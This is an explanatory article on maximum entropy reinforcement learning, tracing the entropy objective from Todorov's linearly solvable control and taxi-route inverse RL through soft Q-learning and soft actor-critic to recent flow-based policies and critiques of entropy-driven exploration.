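# Maximum entropy reinforcement learning, from soft Q-learning to soft actor-critic

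## The entropy objective and its first uses in control and route prediction

Maximum entropy reinforcement learning methods train an agent to collect reward while keeping its choices as random as the reward allows. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes expected reward alone, and at least one optimal behaviour always picks the same action in a given state. The maximum entropy version adds a bonus for randomness at every step, so an agent with two nearly equal options uses both. The idea developed between 2006 and 2010 in two lines of work, one on computing optimal control quickly and one on predicting taxi drivers' routes. It later became the basis of soft Q-learning (2017) and soft actor-critic (2018), two algorithms for training neural networks to act. A term closely related to the entropy bonus is also used when training language models on human feedback.

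### States, values and entropy

An agent in state s takes an action a, receives a reward r(s,a) and arrives in a next state s′ with a probability P(s′|s,a) that depends only on s and a. Such a problem is a Markov decision process. The agent's policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones. The value V(s) is the expected return from a state, and Q(s,a) is the expected return after a particular first action. For the best policy they satisfy the Bellman equation:

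V(s) = max over a of Q(s,a), where Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

The sum is over next states. The equation reduces long-term planning to a one-step choice, but the maximum makes it nonlinear, and standard methods solve it by starting with a guess and repeatedly correcting it.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For a policy in a given state it is H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a), with natural logarithms here and below. It is zero when one action has all the probability and log N when N actions share it equally. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(π‖μ) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/μ(a)), measures how much π differs from another distribution μ, and it is zero only when the two are equal.

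If μ is the uniform distribution over N actions, every μ(a) is 1/N and the divergence becomes

KL(π‖μ) = log N − H(π)

A bonus for entropy and a penalty for departing from the uniform distribution differ by a constant. The constant does not affect which policy is best as long as every state offers the same number of actions and the agent cannot change how long an episode lasts. Otherwise, it builds up with each extra step and can change the best policy.

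### The objective and its one-step solution

The maximum entropy objective is the expected sum, over all steps, of reward plus α times the entropy of the policy in the current state. The temperature α sets the weight of entropy relative to reward. Adamczyk, Rojas and Kulkarni (2026), in *Thermodynamics of Reinforcement Learning Curricula*, write each term as reward minus α log π(a|s), which has the same expected value. Because the objective includes entropy at every step, the agent gains by moving toward states where it will have several good actions to choose from.

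With only one step to plan, the best policy has an exact formula. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, derive it for the more general KL penalty, where the agent maximises Σ π(a) r(a) − α KL(π‖μ). Their derivation starts from a candidate answer:

π_B(a) = μ(a) exp(r(a)/α) / Z, where Z = Σ μ(a) exp(r(a)/α)

Taking the logarithm of π_B and putting it into the definition of KL(π‖π_B) gives, after multiplying by α and rearranging,

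Σ π(a) r(a) − α KL(π‖μ) = α log Z − α KL(π‖π_B)

The left side is the objective. On the right, α log Z does not depend on π, and the remaining term is at most zero. It equals zero only when π equals π_B, so π_B is the unique best policy and α log Z is its value. *A short variational proof of equivalence between policy gradients and soft Q learning* (2017) derives the same result with integrals instead of sums, which covers continuous actions.

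With a uniform μ, the formula becomes the Boltzmann policy, with π(a) proportional to exp(r(a)/α), and the best attainable reward plus entropy bonus is α log Σ exp(r(a)/α). This softened maximum lies between the largest reward and the largest reward plus α log N, where N is the number of actions, and it is higher when more than one action is good. For two actions with rewards 1 and 0, the better action has a probability of about 0.52 at α = 10, about 0.73 at α = 1, and more than 0.9999 at α = 0.1. Multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect on the policy as dividing α by ten, so the temperature α is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards.

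### Todorov's coin and the linear Bellman equation

Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, illustrates the trade-off with a coin. Heads costs 1, tails costs 0, and the coin is fair if nobody interferes. A controller may bias it, but pays the KL divergence between the biased coin and the fair one. This is the one-step problem again, with α = 1, the fair coin as μ and cost as negative reward. The best probability of heads is therefore

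exp(−1) / (exp(−1) + 1) ≈ 0.27

Leaving the coin alone has an average cost of 0.5. Forcing tails every time has a cost of log 2, about 0.69, all of it from biasing the coin. The best bias has a total cost of about 0.38, with 0.27 from the heads that still occur and 0.11 from biasing the coin.

Todorov had built a class of control problems on this trade-off three years earlier, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006). Each state x has a cost q(x) and passive dynamics p(x′|x), the transition probabilities in the absence of control, which are often a random walk. The agent sets new transition probabilities u(x′|x) directly, rather than choosing from a list of actions, and incurs a cost of KL(u‖p) for the change. It must give zero probability to any transition that p rules out, so it cannot jump straight to the goal. Todorov interprets the KL cost as an expected payment, where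 the controller promises a payment for every possible next state before each transition, then pays for the one that occurs.

Let v(x) be the lowest expected total cost from x onwards. The Bellman equation is then

v(x) = q(x) + min over u of ( KL(u‖p) + Σ u(x′|x) v(x′) )

The part in brackets is the coin problem with more sides, where the costs are the future costs of the next states. The best u(x′|x) is proportional to p(x′|x) exp(−v(x′)), and the minimum is −log Σ p(x′|x) exp(−v(x′)). Todorov then substitutes z(x) = exp(−v(x)), which he calls the desirability of a state, and the equation turns into

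z(x) = exp(−q(x)) Σ p(x′|x) z(x′)

The equation no longer contains a minimum and is linear in z. Since z is already known at the goal states, solving one system of linear equations gives z at all the other states. Policy iteration, a standard method, must solve a system of that kind for every policy it tries, then improve the policy and repeat. According to Todorov, the new method takes half the computation of one such round.

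The solution also favours states that leave room for error. In a small example graph of Todorov's, it does not matter which way the agent goes from one state. The random walk is already optimal there, so the control cost is zero. At another state only one direction is good, and departing from the random walk incurs a control cost of 0.6, which makes that state worse than the first.

To test the speed of the method, Todorov computed shortest paths on a 2003 map of the internet with 190,914 routers and 609,066 links. The passive dynamics were a random walk on the map, and every state except the destination had a cost of ρ. Since the KL costs are bounded, they become negligible as ρ grows, and v(x)/ρ approaches the number of links to the destination. With ρ = 40, the linear method ran about five times faster than dynamic programming adapted to the same task, and rounding its answers down recovered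 every path length exactly. Todorov then repeated the test 500 times at each of ten values of ρ between 25 and 70. Low values left some approximation errors and high values made some entries of z numerically zero, but a range in between produced neither error. The comparison did not include dedicated shortest-path algorithms.

The linear equation can also be solved from experience, with a procedure Todorov calls Z-learning. After each transition under the passive dynamics, Z-learning moves its estimate of z(x) towards exp(−q(x)) times the estimate at the next state. It thus learns the costs of optimal behaviour while the system behaves randomly, an early case of learning about one policy from data generated by another. In the 2006 tests, it converged as fast as Q-learning, the standard method for that purpose, on a small grid and clearly faster on a larger one.

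All this works only if the agent can produce the transition probabilities that the solution requires. *The Terminal Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (Esterhuysen and Jonsson, 2026), which still uses the framework, explicitly assumes that any reweighting of the passive dynamics can be achieved by some policy. Deterministic problems meet this condition, but a problem in which a vehicle skids one time in ten fails it if no policy can lower the chance of a skid. The penalty on control must also be a KL divergence, so control is heavily penalized where the passive dynamics have little randomness. With discounting, the equation for z is no longer linear.

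An ordinary problem with a list of actions can sometimes be approximated. Todorov did this for a machine that wears out over 50 time steps, with ten levels of spending on repairs. His policy performed 0.9% worse than the optimum, compared with 64% worse for a random policy, but he had no general bound on the error.

### Inferring rewards from taxi routes

Control derives behaviour from known costs, whereas inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Too many reward functions can do this. For example, if every road in a city has a reward of zero, every route is optimal, including the ones drivers actually took.

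Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe each path ζ by a list of feature counts f(ζ), such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, and assume that its reward is the weighted sum θ·f(ζ) with unknown weights θ. Abbeel and Ng had shown in 2004 that a model whose expected feature counts equal those of the demonstrations earns the same expected reward, whatever the true weights are. But many distributions over paths match the counts, and some of them prefer one path to another for no reason that the data supply. Ziebart and colleagues take the matching distribution with the highest entropy. It has the form

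P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the Boltzmann policy at temperature 1, with whole paths in place of single actions. Paths with equal rewards are equally probable, and one extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as probable.

Fitting the weights means maximising the probability of the observed paths. The gradient of the log-likelihood is the average feature count in the data minus the average under the model:

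f(data) − Σ P(ζ) f(ζ)

If the drivers cover more motorway miles than the model predicts, training raises the weight on motorway miles, and it stops adjusting the weights when the predicted and observed counts agree. For deterministic transitions the problem is convex, so gradient steps lead to the optimum. The model's feature counts can be computed without listing every path. A backward pass from the destination sums exponentiated rewards to give the probability of each turn, and a forward pass then gives the expected number of visits to each road, which is used to calculate the counts.

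Earlier probabilistic methods also used exponentials, but applied them to the ordinary optimal value of each action. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good paths from A to B, two of which share their first stretch. At the first junction both directions have the same optimal value, so the action-based model gives each one half. The separate path therefore gets 50%, and the other two get 25% each. The model gives different probabilities for the return trip from B to A. The maximum entropy model gives each path one third in both directions. Under the softened maximum, a first stretch that leads to two good paths is worth log 2 more than one that leads to a single path, so it is chosen twice as often, or two thirds of the time.

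To test the method, the team collected GPS data from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and about 13,000 trips. They modelled the area as a network of over 300,000 road segments, each with 22 features covering road type, speed, lanes and turns. After discarding roughly 30% of the trips as too short, circular or noisy, they trained on a fifth of the remainder and tested on 7,403 trips. Each model predicted a trip's route from its start and end points.

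| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest time | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-based, most likely path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, lowest-cost path | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The maximum entropy model came first on every measure, and Ziebart and colleagues report the differences as statistically significant. It beat the best rival by only about one percentage point of distance, while that rival beat fastest-time routing by more than five. Most of the improvement over fastest-time routing therefore came from learning drivers' preferences, and a smaller part came from the maximum entropy principle. The principle made a larger difference to the probabilities. If the logarithms are natural, the model gave a typical observed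 route nearly three times the probability that the action-based model did.

Much larger data show a similar pattern. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) applied maximum entropy learning and related methods to a road network with 200 million states. Its final method plans with a random policy for a limited number of steps, then switches to a shortest-path search that takes little compute. This raised the accuracy of driving routes by 15.9% and of two-wheeler routes by 24.1%. In a smaller comparison using the same type of reward model, maximum entropy predicted 50.1% of driving routes exactly, compared with 49.9% for the action-based method and 46.8% for a margin-based one. The action-based method was slightly ahead of maximum entropy on two-wheeler routes.

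Learned weights can predict routes well without being the drivers' real preferences, because the entropy principle picks out one distribution over paths and different rewards can produce it. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) stress this in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of route and activity choice. They point out that transport economists arrived at the same recursion through recursive logit, a model in which random shocks change each road's appeal and travellers then choose the best one. A reward that reproduces today's traffic may therefore still mislead a planner predicting the effect of a new toll or a closed bridge.

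### Random transitions and causal entropy

In a road network, a given turn always leads to the same road. In many other problems, the same action can have several outcomes, and for these the 2008 paper offers only an approximation. It multiplies the exponential weight of each path by the probabilities of its transitions, assuming that randomness has a limited effect on behaviour.

The approximation fails when an action can lead to either a good outcome or a terrible one. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example simplified from Ziebart's thesis. An agent can walk to a goal by a safe route of two steps or try a shortcut that succeeds half the time. The goal is worth 1 and the failed shortcut −100, so the shortcut is worth −49.5 on average. In the 2008 formula, the successful path has weight ½·exp(1) and the failed one ½·exp(−100),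 which is almost zero. The formula therefore treats the shortcut as a certain success with log 2 subtracted from its reward. If the discount factor is low enough to make the longer route unattractive, the formula predicts that the agent will take the shortcut, although the safe route always has the higher expected return.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, trace the fault to the kind of entropy the earlier method maximised. When an agent acts, it does not know how a random transition will turn out, so future states must not inform earlier actions. Causal entropy respects this by summing, over all steps, the entropy of the action given only the states and actions up to that point. Gleave and Toyer show that the entropy of a whole path also includes the randomness of the environment's transitions. Maximising that total therefore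 favours actions merely because their outcomes are uncertain. When transitions are deterministic, they add no entropy and the two methods coincide.

Maximising causal entropy while matching the feature counts again gives a policy proportional to exp(Q(s,a)), with V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s,a)). The repair lies in how Q treats the next state (without discounting):

2008: Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + log Σ P(s′|s,a) exp(V(s′))

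2010: Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

The 2010 version, known as the soft Bellman equation, takes a plain average over outcomes. For the shortcut, the 2008 formula gives about 0.3 and the 2010 version gives −49.5. Todorov's linear equation contains the same logarithm of averaged exponentials as the 2008 formula, but it is correct there because his agent can change the probability of each transition, though it incurs a penalty for doing so.

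Ziebart and colleagues also prove that the maximum causal entropy distribution has the smallest worst-case loss for a forecaster who must predict each action from what has happened so far. The worst case is over all behaviour that has the observed feature counts, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual actions. The 2008 treatment of random transitions has no such guarantee.

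They tried the method on a simulated helicopter, using five deliberately imperfect hovering flights of 100 time steps each. A maximum-margin method learned a poor controller from these flights, since no cost function makes them optimal. The controller from the causal entropy model had a lower true cost than the flights it had learned from. With linear dynamics and quadratic costs, as in this simulator, it is guaranteed to do at least as well as those flights.

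## Soft Q-learning and soft actor-critic, step by step

The soft Bellman equation of the causal entropy model has a temperature of 1 and no discounting. With both restored, it becomes

V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/α), where Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

The first sum is over actions and the second is over next states. V is the soft value and Q is the soft Q-function. In every state the agent faces the one-step problem with Q(s,a) in place of the immediate reward, so the earlier formula for the best attainable reward plus entropy gives V. Q excludes the entropy bonus for the current step, because the agent has already chosen its action, but includes the bonuses for all later steps. The best policy is π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/α). As α approaches zero, V approaches the largest Q-value and the equations reduce to the ordinary Bellman equation.

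The equation can be solved iteratively by guessing Q, computing V from it, computing a new Q from V, and repeating. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017) prove in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* that this converges. Raising every Q-value by ε multiplies each exponential by exp(ε/α), which raises V by exactly ε. So if two guesses for Q differ by at most ε everywhere, their soft values also differ by at most ε. Averaging over next states cannot widen the gap, and discounting shrinks it to at most γε. Each update therefore multiplies the largest difference between any two guesses by at most γ, so there is only one solution and every starting guess converges to it. With γ = 0.99, about 460 updates are enough to reduce the error a hundredfold.

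Boltzmann exploration, an older technique, also chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exponentials, but it uses ordinary Q-values. It randomizes the current choice without planning to reach states where the agent can be random later. The action-based route model had the same fault in the three-path example.

### Continuous actions and soft Q-learning

A robot's motor commands can take any value in a range, so the sum over actions becomes an integral:

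V(s) = α log ∫ exp(Q(s,a)/α) da

When Q is a neural network, this integral has no closed-form solution. Approximating it with a grid of actions is also impractical, since ten values for each joint of a simulated humanoid with 21 joints would make 10²¹ combinations. Choosing an action is just as hard, because the network gives the relative probabilities of actions but no way to draw actions in those proportions. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods can draw them by stepping through many candidates, but this is too slow for a robot that must act many times a second.

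Soft Q-learning, the algorithm that Haarnoja and colleagues introduced, approximates both operations. It estimates the integral by importance sampling, which draws actions from some convenient distribution q and corrects for the choice:

V(s) = α log E[exp(Q(s,a)/α) / q(a)], with a drawn from q

A uniform q works poorly with many joints, because few samples land where the exponential is large. The ideal q is the Boltzmann policy itself, because the ratio inside the brackets then equals exp(V(s)/α) for every action, and a single sample gives V(s) exactly. In practice, the algorithm starts with uniform samples and can switch to its own learned policy later, using 50 samples per state. It then trains Q to match r + γV(s′) on transitions from a replay buffer, which stores up to a million past steps.

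To draw actions, the algorithm trains a second network that turns a state and some random noise into an action. The training method is Stein variational gradient descent, which moves a set of points until they follow a given distribution. For each state, the network usually produces 32 actions, and the method computes a direction for each action a_j:

Δ(a_j) = average over i of [κ(a_i,a_j) ∇Q(s,a_i) + α ∇κ(a_i,a_j)]

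Both gradients are with respect to a_i. The kernel κ measures how similar two actions are, equalling 1 when they are identical and falling towards zero as they move apart. The ∇Q term moves an action towards higher Q-values, using the gradients at nearby actions, and the ∇κ term pushes it away from those nearby actions. Backpropagation then changes the network's weights so that the same noise produces the shifted actions.

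Haarnoja and colleagues point out that their actor update differs only by the kernel term from that of deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a leading off-policy method at the time. DDPG follows the slope of Q to train an actor that outputs one action per state. Without the kernel term, the sampled actions would all move to a peak of Q, and the network would learn a single most probable action instead of the whole distribution.

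One experiment tested this with a point that moves in a plane towards any of four symmetrically placed goals. The soft Q-learning policy produced paths to all four, and when the point was between two goals, the policy's actions formed two separate clusters. DDPG learned to reach only one of the goals, and which one was random.

### Soft policy iteration

Soft Q-learning estimates the Q-function of the optimal policy, so its convergence depends on how closely the sampling network matches the Boltzmann policy. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, avoid this by evaluating the policy that the agent currently has:

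V(s) = E[Q(s,a) − α log π(a|s)], with a drawn from π

This needs no integral of exponentials, and a single action drawn from the policy gives an unbiased estimate. The next step improves the policy by projecting the Boltzmann distribution onto a family Π of distributions that are easy to sample:

π_new = the π′ in Π that minimises KL(π′(·|s) ‖ exp(Q(s,·)/α)/Z(s))

The normalising constant Z(s) is unknown, but it does not depend on π′, so it drops out of the minimisation. Π is usually the family of Gaussians whose mean and spread are computed from the state by a neural network.

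Soft policy iteration alternates evaluation and improvement. It never makes the policy worse, because the new policy is the minimiser over Π and the old policy is also in Π. In every state, the new policy's average of Q_old − α log π_new is therefore at least V_old. Substituting this inequality into the Bellman equation at the next state, then at the one after, and so on, gives Q_new ≥ Q_old for every state and action. Soft policy iteration provably converges to a policy whose soft Q-values are at least as high as those of any other policy in Π.

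The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded and that the number of actions is finite, which keeps the entropy bounded. It also assumes exact updates, which are feasible only when a table can hold every state and action. The projection must succeed in each state separately, but a neural network shares its weights between states. Soft actor-critic has continuous actions, approximate values and incomplete updates, so the theorem motivates the algorithm but does not guarantee that it converges. Even in the tabular case, the theorem guarantees convergence only to the best policy in Π, which may be far from the Boltzmann policy if Π is narrow.

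### The losses and the training loop

Soft actor-critic trains an actor, the network that chooses actions, and two critics, the networks that estimate Q. The original version had another network for V, which the team later found unnecessary. The simpler version comes from Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*. For a stored transition (s, a, r, s′), it draws a new action a′ from the current policy in state s′ and computes a target:

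y = r + γ [min(Q̄₁(s′,a′), Q̄₂(s′,a′)) − α log π(a′|s′)]

Here Q̄₁ and Q̄₂ are slowly changing copies of the critics, which keep the target y steady. The loss for each critic is ½(Q(s,a) − y)², averaged over stored transitions. Because a′ comes from the current policy, the critics can learn off-policy, from transitions in which an earlier policy chose a.

The actor's loss is the KL divergence from the projection step, multiplied by α and without the constant:

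J(π) = E[α log π(a|s) − min(Q₁(s,a), Q₂(s,a))]

The states come from the replay buffer and the actions from the current policy. Taking the smaller of the two critics' estimates counters overestimation. Every critic makes errors, and training an actor to raise the critic's estimate favours actions whose value the critic overestimates. With the minimum, an overestimate has this effect only if both critics share it. The technique came from TD3, an improved version of DDPG. Soft actor-critic could learn even the 21-joint humanoid task with one critic, but a second one made training much faster, especially on the harder tasks.

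The actor's loss is an average over random actions whose distribution changes with the actor's weights φ. To differentiate it, the algorithm writes each action as a function of fixed random noise ε:

a = f(ε;s) = tanh(m(s) + σ(s)ε)

The network outputs m and σ, and tanh keeps each component of the action between −1 and 1. The formula for log π includes a correction for this squashing. For a given ε, the action now varies smoothly with the weights, and the gradient is

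∇_φ α log π(a|s) + [∇_a α log π(a|s) − ∇_a Q(s,a)] ∇_φ f(ε;s)

This reparameterised gradient uses the slope of Q with respect to the action and has lower variance than the common alternative, which uses only the value of Q. Without the entropy terms and the noise used to sample actions, it reduces to DDPG's actor update.

One pass of the training loop goes as follows:

1. The agent draws an action from the policy, carries it out and stores the transition.
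2. The algorithm picks 256 stored transitions at random and computes y for each.
3. Both critics take a gradient step on their losses.
4. The actor takes a gradient step on J(π).
5. The temperature α takes a gradient step of its own, towards a chosen level of entropy.
6. The copies Q̄₁ and Q̄₂ move 0.5% of the way towards the current critics.

### The 2018 benchmarks

Haarnoja and colleagues tested the original version on six simulated robots, from a hopper with three joints to a humanoid with 21. They trained each method five times with different random seeds. DDPG made no progress on the four-legged Ant or on either of the two humanoids. Soft actor-critic performed about as well as the other methods on the easier tasks and clearly better on the harder ones. It also learned considerably faster than proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which must collect new experience for each update.

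Soft Q-learning learned every task, but more slowly than soft actor-critic and with lower final returns, even though it also had two critics. Some of the gap may come from the evaluation, which used the mean of soft actor-critic's action distribution but kept the randomness in soft Q-learning's actions. On Ant, switching to the mean action raised soft actor-critic's returns.

### Reward scale and automatic temperature

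These results depended on choosing a reward multiplier for each task. The original version fixed α at 1 and multiplied the rewards by 5 for four of the robots, 10 for the 21-joint humanoid and 20 for the other humanoid. These multipliers correspond to temperatures of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. On Ant, too small a multiplier left the policy almost uniform, so it failed to exploit the reward. With too large a multiplier, the policy improved quickly at first but then became nearly deterministic and got stuck at a poor solution. A good temperature can also become unsuitable during training, because rewards grow as the policy improves.

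The follow-up paper replaces the fixed temperature with a constraint. The agent maximises reward alone, provided that its average entropy stays at or above a target H̄. The temperature becomes the multiplier that enforces the constraint, with the loss

J(α) = α (H(π) − H̄)

where H(π) is the average entropy over the sampled states. When the policy is more random than the target, a gradient step lowers α, and when it is less random, α rises. Since only the average counts, the policy can be nearly deterministic where one action is clearly best and more random elsewhere.

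Haarnoja and colleagues set H̄ to minus the number of action dimensions, for example −6 for a robot with six joints. The entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative. For a uniform distribution, it is the logarithm of the width, so a width of 0.37 gives −1. The target therefore allows about as much randomness as a uniform choice from 18% of each joint's range. This rule worked well on all the benchmark tasks, although the theory behind the temperature updates assumes convexity, which neural networks lack.

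The target entropy still has to be chosen. In *Mean Flow Policy Optimization*, Dong, Zhang and Cheng (2026) prefer −0.5 per dimension for a more flexible type of policy. In their tests, setting the target too low could suppress exploration, and setting it too high could reduce reward.

### Trials on real robots

Using the automatic temperature, Haarnoja and colleagues trained the Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, to walk without simulation. Training took 160,000 time steps, or about two hours, and a person had to reset the robot when it fell or drifted too far. They also had to tailor the reward, which combined forward speed with penalties for pitching and for tucking the front legs under the body, the most common causes of failure. After training only on flat ground, the robot walked on a slope, pushed through wooden blocks and went down steps. They credit entropy maximisation for this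 ability to handle new terrain and obstacles, but they report no Minitaur controller trained without it.

In another trial, a robotic hand with three fingers and nine joints learned to turn a valve to a set position. Learning from camera images took 300,000 steps, or 20 hours including resets and network training. When the networks received the valve's position directly, learning took 3 hours, compared with 7.4 hours for PPO on the same task in an earlier report.

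### What the Gaussian gave up

Soft actor-critic's Gaussian has a single peak, so it cannot represent two distinct good actions with a bad one between them. Because of the direction of the KL divergence, the projection tends to fit one peak and leave out the other. If the Boltzmann policy has two equal, well-separated peaks, a Gaussian that matches one of them exactly has a divergence of log 2, about 0.69. A Gaussian wide enough to cover both must also give probability to the bad actions in between, which can make the divergence far larger.

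Flow-based policies can represent both. They draw Gaussian noise and move it along a learned velocity field until it becomes an action, and different noise samples can end at different peaks. Diffusion policies work similarly but usually need 10 to 20 steps per action. The two obstacles from 2017 reappear in new forms because standard flow training needs samples from the Boltzmann policy and the entropy term needs each action's probability density.

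*Boosting Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning via One-Step Flow Matching* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses both with a method called FLAME. It generates candidate actions, weights each by exp(Q/α), and divides by the sum of the weights, so the unknown constant Z cancels. It obtains the density by tracking how much the velocity field stretches or compresses the space of actions. One version, FLAME-R, integrates this change along the flow. The other, FLAME-M, is designed for speed. It acts in one step but uses five steps to estimate the density during training, because a one-step estimate is badly biased.

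On a four-goal task like the one from 2017, soft actor-critic reached only one goal, while both versions of FLAME reached all four. FLAME without its entropy term also reached only one, so a flexible policy alone was not enough. Li and colleagues also ran ten simulated control tasks with five seeds each. The table, which includes the diffusion method SDAC, gives computing times and average returns on three of these tasks, where higher returns are better.

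| Method | HalfCheetah | Humanoid | Pusher | Time per action | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 11,380 | 4,623 | −30.5 | 0.037 ms | 26 min |
| TD3 | 7,942 | 5,824 | −26.2 | – | – |
| SDAC | 11,166 | 5,590 | −38.1 | 0.884 ms | 63 min |
| FLAME-R | 11,945 | 6,987 | −30.1 | 0.134 ms | 72 min |
| FLAME-M | 10,600 | 6,301 | −22.7 | 0.085 ms | 107 min |

FLAME-R beat soft actor-critic by about 50% on Humanoid but by only 5% on HalfCheetah, where the difference is about the size of the variation between seeds. It also took almost three times as long to train. The soft actor-critic baseline may have been weak, because on Reacher, a simple arm task, it scored −67, compared with −3.6 for TD3 and −6.9 for PPO.

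Dong and colleagues' method takes two flow steps per action and trains an extra network to estimate the density. It matched or beat diffusion methods on most tasks with about half their training time, but took 0.46 ms per action, compared with 0.15 ms for soft actor-critic. These results cannot be attributed to the flow policy alone, because the method also uses a critic that predicts the whole distribution of returns, and in tests it generates several actions and picks the one with the highest Q-value. Since a deterministic policy can be optimal for ordinary reward, Dong and colleagues justify the more flexible policy by better exploration during training.

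*Drift, Then Spread* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does not use the density. Its one-step policy alternates between moving actions up the slope of Q and matching its own distribution with added noise. These steps closely resemble the uphill and repulsive terms of soft Q-learning. The method had the highest combined return of 14 methods on five simulated robots and took 0.15 ms per action. However, its critics leave out the entropy term, so, like Boltzmann exploration, it does not plan for later randomness.

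## Whether the entropy term improves exploration and robustness

An agent that acts partly at random tries things that a fixed policy would not, so maximum entropy methods might explore better. Haarnoja and colleagues tested this in 2017 by comparing soft Q-learning with DDPG, which learns a single action for each state. In one test, a simulated swimming snake earned a reward equal to its speed, forwards or backwards, and a larger reward for crossing a finish line ahead of it. Every soft Q-learning run kept trying both directions until it found the finish line, then settled on swimming forwards. Of the DDPG runs, 80% settled on swimming forwards and 20% backwards. In another test, a four-legged robot had to reach a target in a maze with two passages that looked identical at first, but a barrier blocked one of them. All the soft Q-learning runs found the open passage, compared with 60% of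 the DDPG runs.

Soft Q-learning and DDPG had networks of the same size and the same extra exploration noise. However, soft Q-learning had both an entropy term and a policy that could represent several distinct actions, while DDPG had neither, so the tests cannot show which feature made the difference. The later four-goal tests of FLAME suggest that both features are needed, since methods with just one of them reached only one goal.

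Haarnoja and colleagues also trained the four-legged robot to run in any direction, then used this policy as the starting point for learning to run along hallways. The robot learned faster this way than with DDPG from scratch. Pretraining with DDPG gave a poor start, because the robot had already learned to run in one arbitrary direction. However, the robot covered more ground at lower temperatures, which put more weight on the reward for speed, although its paths became less varied.

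"Soft Actor-Critic: Off-Policy Maximum Entropy Deep Reinforcement Learning with a Stochastic Actor" compares the algorithm with a deterministic variant that had no entropy term. On the 21-joint humanoid, results varied far more across five runs of the variant than across five of the full algorithm. But the variant also lacked the separate network for V, and it explored with noise of a fixed size, whereas soft actor-critic learns how much noise to use. Any of these differences could have caused the extra variation. On the other five robots, the variant performed about as well as the full algorithm.

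### Randomness and ignorance

O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, object that this kind of randomness does not reflect the agent's uncertainty. In their example, an agent chooses repeatedly among N actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1, and actions 3 to N give slightly less. Action 2 gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, and the agent considers both equally likely. If there are many rounds to play, the agent should try action 2 immediately, because compared with action 1 it gets 3 less in a single round if the reward is −2, but 1 more in every round if the reward is 2.

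The Boltzmann policy uses only the expected reward of each action, and the expected reward of action 2 is 0. With 1,000 actions and a temperature of 1, it chooses action 2 about once in 2,700 rounds. Lowering the temperature makes that choice even rarer, and raising it cannot push the probability above 1 in 1,000. Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, solves the problem quickly. In each round, it samples one of the possible worlds according to their current probabilities and acts as if that world were real. It therefore has an even chance of trying action 2 in each round until it does.

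The Boltzmann policy also assigns equal probability to two actions with the same estimated value, even if the agent has tried one a million times and the other only once. O'Donoghue and colleagues accept that such algorithms perform well when exploration is not the main difficulty.

Soft Q-learning and soft actor-critic reward an agent for reaching states where its later actions will be more random. This might still lead the agent to unfamiliar states, because its policy is often most random where it has had little training.

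### Removing entropy from the critics

*Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) tests whether planning for later randomness helps. It distinguishes the entropy cost, a term in the actor's loss, from the entropy reward, a term in the critics' target that accounts for later randomness. The SACLite variant keeps the entropy cost and drops the entropy reward. The SACZero variant keeps both but subtracts a running average from the entropy reward, so that it is about zero on average.

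The entropy reward can do harm when the agent affects how long an episode lasts. Yu and colleagues show this with a chain of five positions. The agent starts at the left end and loses 0.05 per step, and the episode ends when it reaches the right end. Its action is a number between −1 and 1, and only numbers from 0.8 upwards move it right. A uniform policy has an entropy of log 2, about 0.7, so with α = 0.2 the agent receives a bonus of about 0.14 per step. Its net gain is about 0.09 for every step it stays in the chain, which makes finishing unattractive.

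Over nine runs with this fixed temperature, soft actor-critic made hardly any progress, while SACLite and SACZero learned the task. With automatic temperature, soft actor-critic eventually succeeded in every run, but it needed more experience than the variants. The entropy of a continuous policy can also be negative. The bonus then becomes a penalty for each step, and the agent may make the opposite error of ending episodes too early.

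The same problem appeared on a simulated two-legged walker, which earned a reward of up to 300 for covering the whole course and lost 100 if it fell. After about a million steps of training with soft actor-critic, the robot began to do the splits and stay in place, collecting entropy bonuses until the time limit. The temperature fell soon afterwards, but the robot was still struggling to recover at two million steps. SACZero learned much better on this course but did worse than SACLite on a harder one with pits and stairs. SACLite was among the best methods on both courses.

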